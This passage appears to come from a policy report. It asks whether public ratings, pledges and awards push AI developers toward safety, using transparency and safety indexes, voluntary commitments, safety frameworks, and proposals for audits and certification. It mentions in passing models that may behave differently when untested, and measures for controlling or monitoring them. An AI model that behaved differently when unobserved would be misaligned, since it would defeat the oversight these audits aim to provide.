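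Plants may also have reported figures that were too low. The main measure was lower when plants took their own readings than when officials did, by 13% at plants with poor records and 24% at plants with good ones. The researchers allowed for this, and it did not change the main result. Still, the larger gap at plants with good records is a reason not to trust a company just because it has a good reputation.

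Johnson's results count against the objection more directly, because employers also fixed kinds of violations that the publicised workplace had not committed, and fewer workers were seriously hurt. Employers had good reason to be thorough, since OSHA has hundreds of standards and a manager can't know in advance which ones an inspector will check. The effect might have been narrower if OSHA had published a short list of standards it would grade.

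The evidence for neglect is thin in these two cases, but the studies were narrow. The PROPER studies measured water pollution and don't report whether the same plants sent more waste into the air or into landfill. The other violations in the OSHA case were also violations of OSHA's rules, so a future inspector could find them. Nobody has shown that public blame leads firms to take more care over problems that no one is likely to check, and much alignment work deals with such problems.

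### Which conditions hold for alignment effort

PROPER graded something officials could measure. They could sample river waste without the plant owner's help and compare it with the previous year's sample. About two thirds of the readings in the main study came from outside the plant. Alignment effort has no such measure. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to see most of what matters, and METR could not rule out misalignment at Anthropic even with the company's cooperation.

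Officials also had a legal limit to grade against, so they did not have to decide how much pollution was acceptable. No law sets how much alignment work is enough, so a ministry that graded AI developers would have to draw the line between red and blue itself, and defend it against companies with far better lawyers than the Indonesian factories had. A grade for whether a developer reports incidents on time would be easier to defend.

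Developers can easily improve some safety practices but not others. Anthropic could presumably have applied its biological filters to contractors' chats sooner if a public grade had depended on it. But if a developer got a poor grade because its models might behave differently when nobody is testing them, neither it nor anyone else would know how to fix the problem in six months. The developer might reasonably decide that public relations was a better investment.

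Other conditions are easier to meet. BAPEDAL wanted to grade 1,500 to 2,000 plants but had reached only 324 when PROPER collapsed in 1998. A government could grade every frontier developer in one short report, as private groups already try to do, and the press would cover it. OSHA's press releases worked because workers had bargaining power. Few of the developers' staff are unionised, but their researchers are scarce and can easily find another job, which may give them similar power. This is a guess, and researchers with valuable shares in the company may be less willing to leave.

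Governments choose whether to back public grades with the prospect of regulation. Indonesia's regulator was weak, and the grades still worked for a few years, but firms could see that the state was starting to take pollution seriously. A government that promised never to regulate AI developers and then graded them would give up that advantage.

The private warning would be the easiest part to copy. It gives a developer time to correct its own mistakes and the graders', and in Indonesia much of the benefit came before the public heard anything. But six months is a long time for a frontier developer, so the warning would have to cover how the company tests and monitors its models in general, not a single model.

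## How AI developers have responded to public grades and pledges

Private groups have graded AI developers in public since 2023, and governments have collected pledges from many of the same companies. This record is the closest evidence on whether developers change their practices to look good, because it covers frontier AI developers instead of factories. But nobody measured alignment effort beforehand, whereas officials in Indonesia had measured river waste before they graded factories, so what companies publish is much easier to see than what they do. Most of the graders are also private, and a government's grade might influence developers more or less than a private one.

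### Points for openness

Of these public grades, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has run the longest. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other products build on. A team from Stanford and other universities scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item the company adequately discloses. The items include the computing power used in training, the outside groups that tested the model for risks, and protection for whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three editions.

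| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is the best evidence that a public grade has changed what AI developers do. For the first edition, the team used only what companies had already published. For the second, it asked them to report on their own practices, and each company released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. For three smaller developers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer), new disclosures made up about half the score. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one.

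A selection effect can't easily explain these disclosures, because the companies made them in documents written for the index. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. But disclosure takes little effort compared with alignment work. For instance, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which didn't require them to build anything differently.

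The average then fell by 17 points, but it is hard to know how much of the fall reflects a real decline in transparency. The team replaced or rewrote many of the items and made several stricter so that vague disclosures would no longer count, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, on a rough calculation from the group averages that Wan and colleagues report.

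Companies that the team had scored before also lost points. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37. Harder questions probably explain some of the losses, but in a few cases companies stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

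Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, a public rating might push a careless developer to match its competitors but not to surpass them. Similarly, few of Indonesia's factories tried to rise above a blue rating.

The suggestion is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the companies' positions, which could have another cause. These developers compete closely and may all be withholding the same information about data and computing power. Not every company avoids the bottom, either, as xAI scored 14. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023. By 2025 they ranked last and second to last, and apparently neither thought its earlier rank was worth the effort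 of keeping.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. Like the next two companies in the ranking, it sells mainly to businesses, which have more use for this kind of documentation than consumers do. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mostly on how much each company prioritises it, and less on industry-wide incentives. This means that after three editions, the index had not become a strong incentive for the whole industry.

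A government award for openness would have gone to IBM in 2025. IBM may well have deserved it, but the award would have done little to make the most capable models safer, because other companies build them.

### Letter grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practice more broadly. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six domains. Most of it was already public, and a survey of the companies filled some gaps. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They judged companies against a fixed standard, without ranking them, and could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domains.

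| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | F | No |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | No |
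| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | No |

The existential safety domain comes closest to measuring alignment effort. It covers a company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models it uses internally, and its safety research. The three leaders did better than the rest in this domain because of their research and support for outside researchers, but the reviewers did not think any of the three had an explicit strategy.

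OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean very little, since it missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth was more substantial, because it had published a fuller safety framework and tested its models more. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including children. Part of xAI's fall may be due to the headings on safety incidents and military use that the institute had added since the last edition.

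It is hard to find a safety practice that any company changed because of its grade. Meta's new framework came as legal deadlines approached, so the law could explain the timing at least as well as a grade could. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", but gives no example. Tegmark is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in the survey being seen as influential.

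Companies have not responded to at least one criticism. In 2026, reviewers were still complaining, as they had in earlier editions, that safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. The Future of Life Institute now lists steps each company could take to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblower protection policy. If companies ignore even these steps, it will be hard to argue that they care much about the grade.

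Participation in the survey is the clearest response so far. Tegmark told Axios that companies showed little or no interest at first, but that more than half now take part. The growth seems to have stopped. Five of eight companies took part in the previous edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and five of nine did in 2026. xAI dropped out, and none of the three companies that later received an F answered the survey.

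The survey brings out information that companies had not published, such as details of their rules for whistleblowers. But answering it is one of the 37 graded headings, so a company can improve its grade slightly by filling in the form. Participation therefore shows that some developers will do a few days' work for a better grade, but not that they would delay a model for one.

Mistral objected to its F, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection about open models has some merit. One heading, for instance, is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is much harder once they have the model on their own computers. But the reviewers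 also marked Mistral down for not having a safety framework, which it could publish while keeping its models open.

The institute isn't a neutral examiner. Under another of the 37 headings, the experts consider whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Several members of its panel are also prominent advocates of action against extreme AI risks. A single heading can't account for an F, but this one gives a company with a poor grade an excuse to dismiss the grade as political.

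### What companies did about their White House promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. On average, the companies earned a yes on 53% of the questions.

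| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images so that people can trace them | 92% |
| Public reports on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Having testers attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
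| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The lower figure gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, no credit for security. Wang and colleagues report both.)

The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other half still averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Security may look worse than it is, because a company with good defences has reason not to describe them.

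The promise closest to alignment work was to advance AI safety research. Its wording was so loose that 12 of the 16 companies got credit for it, including Apple, which scored only 13% overall. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, partly because they could not tell what some promises required. They usually gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

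OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. The seven companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the promises already fitted the first group's business better. They could not tell whether the pledge had caused any of these results.

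A few results do look like responses to the pledge. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to their models for risk assessment. They were the only two companies to get credit for sharing information with government. They might have made the agreements anyway, but officials could at least cite the pledge when they asked.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what a company must do, suit each promise to the companies making it, and require those companies to report publicly on what they changed. If companies had published a report six months after signing, outsiders would not have had to search hundreds of documents for signs of compliance. Anthropic already has a page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one, and other companies could easily do the same.

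### The frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, a promise that is easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of them had done so, which is a respectable result for a promise that no court could enforce. It lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

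The frameworks themselves are less impressive. Stelling and colleagues, who work for or with the non-profit SaferAI, scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | Safety framework | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | Did not sign |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) |
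| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | Did not sign |
| Naver | 10% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two columns use different standards, so Anthropic's lower score after Seoul does not mean it did worse than after the White House pledge. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company currently meets. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

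The frameworks are particularly weak on the risks that alignment research addresses. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Anthropic promised to develop an argument that its models were safe, but gave no plan for producing one, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches. Nobody knows how to solve the problem, so a more specific promise might have been dishonest. But with promises this vague, a company could follow its framework fully while doing very little alignment work.

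The scores also measure only what companies wrote, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and some companies did not keep their written commitments. xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

A more recent pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates only from November 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the signatories have kept it. (It is separate from the Paris Call of 2018, which concerns cybersecurity.)

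### Did one developer's good practice spread?

Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top", in which competitors feel pressure to copy its good practices. If this is true, an award to one developer could improve the whole industry.

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that reputation influences AI developers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. No law required a framework then, so the likely explanations are reputation, competitors' example and the developers' own worries about their models. The later frameworks are weaker evidence, because by then governments had asked companies to write them.

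Companies do not appear to have copied the best parts of one another's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework matching the best existing one on each criterion would score 54%, but the median framework scored only 18%. Anthropic, for example, has a senior officer who oversees its framework and can receive anonymous reports that staff are breaking it. Eight of the other eleven companies describe no comparable post.

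The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern in 2026. Of the nine companies it assessed, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Only Anthropic had published both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a description of how the models should behave. So competitors copied the idea of having a framework, but little of what the leading companies do with one. Cost can't fully explain this, because publishing an existing whistleblower policy costs almost nothing.

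For 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. G42, for instance, promised a yearly outside audit of its compliance, and Nvidia promised regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on its promises.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Competition among developers on safety has worked least well for the most demanding promise, which is to stop training or withhold a dangerous model until adequate safeguards are ready. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this commitment, according to the Future of Life Institute.

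Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what they do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind's framework lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the release adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

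Google DeepMind also removed some numbers from its framework. An earlier version defined one danger level partly by whether AI sped up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version refers only to "historical rates", which is harder to check. However, the same revision extended the framework to cover manipulation and misalignment.

The sequence of events at xAI looks worse. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold on tests of hacking ability. In August it published the final framework without the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not claim to know why the thresholds were dropped, and xAI published no explanation.

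A developer can reasonably argue for dropping a promise to pause alone, because stopping while others continue may give up its lead to less careful companies and reduce the total danger only a little. In Gan's model, one lab that slows down by itself achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its decision with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also said they would support a slowdown or pause if it bound the other leading developers too.

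A serious weakness of promises that depend on competitors is that risk can keep rising even if everyone keeps them. In an invented example, two developers each promise never to release a model more than a tenth riskier than the other's latest. If they start at a 1% chance of disaster and take turns releasing models that are each a tenth riskier than the last, the chance reaches 2.6% after ten releases. No framework states the rule this precisely. The offers of a joint pause don't solve this problem yet, because they leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

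One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This is too hard on Anthropic, because Google DeepMind already had a clause about competitors, which Stelling and colleagues scored before Anthropic changed its policy. Anthropic's own earlier version also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, provided that it admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. The developers may have copied one another's exceptions, or all felt the same pressure to keep up. Either way, none of the four valued a reputation as a careful developer enough to keep the original promise.

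The AI Safety Index's grades did little to reward keeping a pledge. Between two editions, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, yet it kept its C+ and first place, and its B− for safety frameworks was still the highest grade in that domain. The reviewers condemned the change, but the overall grade averages six domains and the pause is one consideration among many, so improvements elsewhere may have offset any loss. A government that cares most about one promise would do better to make keeping it a condition of any good grade.

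### Reputation or the law?

Developers improved some of their documents at about the time that laws began to require publishing them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. New York also has a frontier AI law, and Illinois has one that requires independent audits.

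Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's experts were grading the same companies at the time, so simply comparing grades before and after would mean crediting reputation with changes that the law may have caused, such as Meta's rise to fourth place.

Comparing companies in different legal positions is a rough way to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the laws. Naver and G42 are based outside Europe and California, in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Both signed the pledge at Seoul and published frameworks, so the pledge probably had some effect of its own. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have published nothing similar. That comparison is weaker, because companies willing to sign were probably more willing to write a framework anyway. Chinese companies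 may also focus on the government's rules and draft standards, since voluntary promises are less common in China.

Neither explanation fits Mistral well. It signed the Seoul commitments and is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules, but it still had not published a framework in mid-2026. It may have given one to the AI Office in private, in which case the law had an effect the public cannot see.

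Before the laws, reputation and pledges seem to have led several developers to write frameworks and a few to let outsiders test their models. But they did not make the promises precise or hold the leading developers to the expensive ones. The law is more likely to keep frameworks in place, but it could also make them vaguer. If California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will prefer "we may consider a pause" to "we will pause". Nobody has shown that this caused any of the 2026 changes, but Anthropic did publish a separate compliance framework in December 2025, two months before it removed the unilateral pause from its voluntary policy.

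Voluntary practice may have had its largest effect by shaping laws. According to Stelling and colleagues, legislators used the companies' frameworks as a source and a point of reference. Once one developer follows a practice, it is also harder for others to call it impossible. The Indian committee hoped for this sequence when it put voluntary measures before binding ones. This process is slower than the race to the top that Anthropic described, but laws can apply to a company like xAI, which has an F and no longer answers the survey.

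## How recognition can mislead or favour, and the safeguards proposed

A recognition scheme could get developers to work harder on safety and still leave the public worse off. Customers may trust a company with a seal more than they should, legislators may put off passing a law, officials may honour their friends, and small firms may lose business because they can't afford to apply. The fifth premise is that the gains outweigh these harms. There is little direct evidence from AI schemes, so this section relies mostly on economic theory, other industries, and an American programme that selects "trusted partners" but isn't an award scheme.

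### True statements and false impressions

The cruise line Royal Caribbean once publicised its advanced wastewater treatment, but it had installed the equipment on only three of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) uses the case to illustrate greenwashing, in which a company discloses the good news about its conduct and withholds the bad, so that people form too favourable a picture. Ethics washing in AI can work the same way, since a developer can mislead people without saying anything false by choosing which facts to present.

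Readers can partly correct for this. In a simplified version of Lyon and Maxwell's model, a developer has two areas of work, such as outside testing and the monitoring of models that only its own staff use. It is equally likely to be careful or careless in each area, and has an 80% chance of knowing which. It publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Out of 100 such areas, it would publish good news about 40 and say nothing about the other 60. It would know it had been careless in 40 of those 60 and wouldn't know about the remaining 20, half of which it would have handled carefully. A reader can therefore infer that an area the developer doesn't mention has a 10 in 60 chance, about 17%, of having been handled carefully.

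A seal can undo this healthy suspicion. If a ministry certifies the outside testing, the reader may assume that officials checked the monitoring too. The investors in Lyon and Maxwell's model never make that mistake, so a badly worded seal could probably do more harm than the model implies.

Official programmes have let companies report selectively before. Lyon and Maxwell cite research on a US Department of Energy register of voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases. Electric utilities that took part reported reductions for 1995–2003, but their total emissions rose, while those of utilities outside the register fell. This was legal because companies could report only their successful projects. An AI developer could similarly enter only its most carefully tested model for a seal.

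One remedy is to punish companies that report selectively. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, greenwash falls when activists look harder for it, but companies that people already expect to do well may stop disclosing anything. They have little to gain from more good news and could suffer if something bad turns up later. The model gives more support to internal monitoring. If the developer in the example knew the truth about 95% of its work instead of 80%, a silent area would have only a 5% chance of being in good order, so keeping quiet would gain it very little. A scheme could therefore require applicants to monitor all their own models, including those they would rather not discuss.

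Even an honest seal can confuse people who don't know how strict it is. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, point out that someone who sees a label has to judge the product and the label at the same time. As an invented example, suppose people think a new AI seal is equally likely to be strict or lax. A developer with a good reputation has an 80% chance of passing a strict test, one with a bad reputation has a 10% chance, and both would certainly pass a lax test. If the developer with the good reputation gets the seal, the chance that the seal is strict falls from 50% to 44%. If the one with the bad reputation gets it, the chance falls to 9%.

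A seal is least useful to the developer that most needs to prove it has improved. If that developer holds the seal, it also becomes less valuable to everyone else, so a careful developer might not apply for it. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member.

A label is a weaker sign of quality when there are many labels. Harbaugh and colleagues assume that companies pick the toughest label they qualify for, but that consumers can't tell which label is toughest. If quality and standards are both spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average company scores 50. Consumers should then expect a labelled company to score 67 if there is one label, 57 if there are five, and 54 if there are ten. Companies may still feel forced to pay for a label, because consumers would think very badly of a company without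 one.

AI may be heading this way. Dubai already gives companies letter grades for their contribution to its economy, and the Future of Life Institute gives AI companies letter grades for safety.

The best reply is that a government is well placed to make one label famous. If customers expect every company that meets a particular standard to display its label, the label becomes informative again, even when customers don't know exactly how strict the standard is. But a ministry could also use its publicity to make the label for a weak standard famous. Harbaugh and colleagues designed their model for consumer markets, and the confusion probably matters less for large business customers, who have good reason to find out what a label means.

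### When a voluntary scheme delays a law

When India's IT ministry released its AI guidelines in November 2025, its secretary, S. Krishnan, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) objects that the guidelines contain little on who is liable when AI does harm, and that they include complaints about slow enforcement of existing laws but no explanation of how to speed it up. Sinha thinks the guidelines mainly gave the government a framework to show at the international AI summit it was about to host.

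This is weak evidence that recognition displaces law, because the guidelines followed from the ministry's earlier decision against a law. India also made an exception for deepfakes, which were politically sensitive, and moved to require platforms to label them. Voluntary measures may delay a law mainly when few voters are asking for one. That is a worry for alignment, which is much harder to explain to voters than deepfakes are.

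How much delay would it take to make a scheme harmful? Suppose a law would arrive in T years without the scheme, and the scheme achieves a fraction f of what the law would. The scheme does some good during those T years, but loses the rest of the law's benefit for every year of extra delay, d. It is worth having only if

d < f × T / (1 − f).

Suppose the law is three years away. If the scheme is half as effective as the law, it can delay the law by up to three years before it does net harm. If it is a tenth as effective, it can delay the law by up to four months. One-tenth is probably closer for the most expensive safety work, since four leading developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause once keeping them looked costly.

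The Indian committee replies that voluntary measures can supply the evidence for later rules, as developers' safety frameworks did to some extent. But if the evidence comes only from volunteers, officials learn least about the companies that most need rules. The evidence also has to reach the legislature.

Recognition could also be worth keeping after a law has passed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry that companies will meet minimum standards and then stop. An honour could reward work beyond the minimum, but it would then be important that the honour gave no exemption from the law.

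### The American "trusted partners"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order, which is mainly about cybersecurity, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for powerful new models. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and officials help the developer choose those partners.

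The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of partners. Early access could let a bank or a power company find and fix weaknesses in its software before attackers get the same model.

"Trusted partner" is therefore not an ethics award, since officials could sensibly choose an electricity network because an attack on it would hurt millions of people, even if the company had never considered AI ethics. The order doesn't honour the developers either. A model falls under the framework if its hacking ability passes a threshold set by a classified test, so a more dangerous model is more likely to qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy away from AI safety, including alignment with human values, and towards security.

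The programme is still a useful warning, because officials are awarding a valuable status with "trusted" in its name without explaining how a company qualifies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But The San Juan Daily Star reports that the government will keep the list of trusted institutions and the details of the framework secret. The administration finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on September 10.

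When the criteria are secret, companies can't work towards them but can still try to please the people who decide, which makes favouritism easy even if nobody intends it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions, who said that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Participants also have limited ability to challenge a decision that their model falls under the order, because records are classified and there is no defined standard, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

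In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) argues that the order lets the administration "make winners and losers". Hickok contrasts it with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish their criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

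The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves AI releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* finds this hard to reconcile with the administration's actions. In June the administration blocked two Anthropic models over national security concerns and restored access only after weeks of negotiation.

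Critics object that outsiders could not tell if officials began choosing or refusing partners for political reasons. None of them shows that this has happened. Anthropic attended the White House meeting on the framework in August, although the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, so the administration was not inviting only its allies.

The government has a good reason to keep the test itself secret. Hickok acknowledges that publishing it would help adversaries learn which attacks American officials can detect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepts that argument for the test but told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." That distinction seems right. An ethics award would have even less reason for secrecy, since publishing a rule that winners must disclose incidents within 30 days,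 for example, would reveal nothing useful to a foreign hacker.

### Companies that can't afford to apply

A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost about 0.004% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion, but a fifth of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million. Small companies can also be harmed even if they don't apply. In Harbaugh and colleagues' model, with quality and standards again spread evenly, people expect a company to score 50 out of 100 if nobody uses labels. Once people expect every company that meets the standard to have a label, they expect a company without one to score 33, so a careful company that couldn't pay for the audit would look like one that had failed it.

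Smaller American developers have a similar worry about the White House framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some developers of these models fear that customers will move to "government-approved" closed models, while others see an advantage in facing fewer obstacles as they try to catch up. So far these are predictions, and Nolan gives no figures for lost sales.

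Lack of information can be as much of a barrier as lack of money. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), companies that weren't invited to the August meeting did not know what the framework contained. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

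A government can lower the cost by charging nothing, as Dubai does, or by asking less of companies that pose less risk, as Denmark does. It can also limit an award to frontier developers, so that nobody thinks less of a small firm that makes scheduling software for not having won. Some exclusion is reasonable in any case, because a company that can afford to train one of the world's most capable models should also be able to afford to have it checked.

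### Proposals for certificates and audits

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues draw on management research in *AI Certification* (2021) to identify two ways a certificate can fail. A company may display the certificate without putting its requirements into practice, or may follow every requirement without achieving the scheme's purpose. Inspections help with the first problem but not the second, because a developer could give every engineer the required ethics training and still release a badly aligned model.

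Cihon and colleagues recommend basing certificates on governance criteria that will stay useful, such as ethics training, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. This is practical, since a test can go out of date within months. But the criteria that last longest tend to be the least directly related to the model itself, so a scheme that relied heavily on them would be stable but not very informative about alignment.

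Papakonstantinou and colleagues want AI certificates to depend on outcomes. They compare AI to cars, which buyers judge by performance tests and reports from the road rather than by the dealer's assurances about how carefully the factory built them. Most AI tests cover a model before release, but its effects also depend on who uses it, for what purpose and under whose supervision. The proposed certificate would combine basic governance requirements with independent evidence that a system does good in use.

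Such a certificate could also help honest companies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it information to use against it, while a developer that says little avoids this risk. A certifier could examine the weaknesses in confidence and publish only its conclusion.

Outcomes are much better evidence about common problems than about rare disasters. A hospital can count how often an AI tool misses a tumour. But if a developer's systems had a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the developer would still have about a 5% chance of going five years without one. A good record over a few years is therefore weak evidence about the kind of failure that most concerns alignment researchers, and proof that a system is useful is weaker still.

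*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would suit frontier developers better. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They could interview staff and see how the company trains its models and allocates its computing power. Someone could then at least ask how much computing power goes to alignment, though companies could still argue about what to count.

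The proposal has four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. At the first level, which reflects the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and concede that the third and fourth aren't feasible yet.

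An honour that displayed the assurance level would reduce false confidence if people understood that the level describes how thorough the audit was. They might instead read "Level 2" as a safety score, even though a careless company could get a very thorough audit.

Several of the other safeguards concern the auditors, who would have to disclose financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor, although who pays remains an open question. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, in a role similar to that of the US accounting oversight board, which supervises the firms that audit public companies. Findings would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed, and a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

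Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI systems, so some of them could gain work from these recommendations. They also have the most experience of what companies refuse to show. The shortage of auditors is a larger problem, and the paper lists it among the most urgent challenges.

### An award for frontier developers

A government using these ideas in an annual award could call it the External Scrutiny Award, because a jury can check whether a developer lets outsiders examine its work but can't yet check whether its models are aligned. The name "Trusted AI Award" would attract more attention but would mislead people.

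| Feature | Rule | Harm it mainly addresses |
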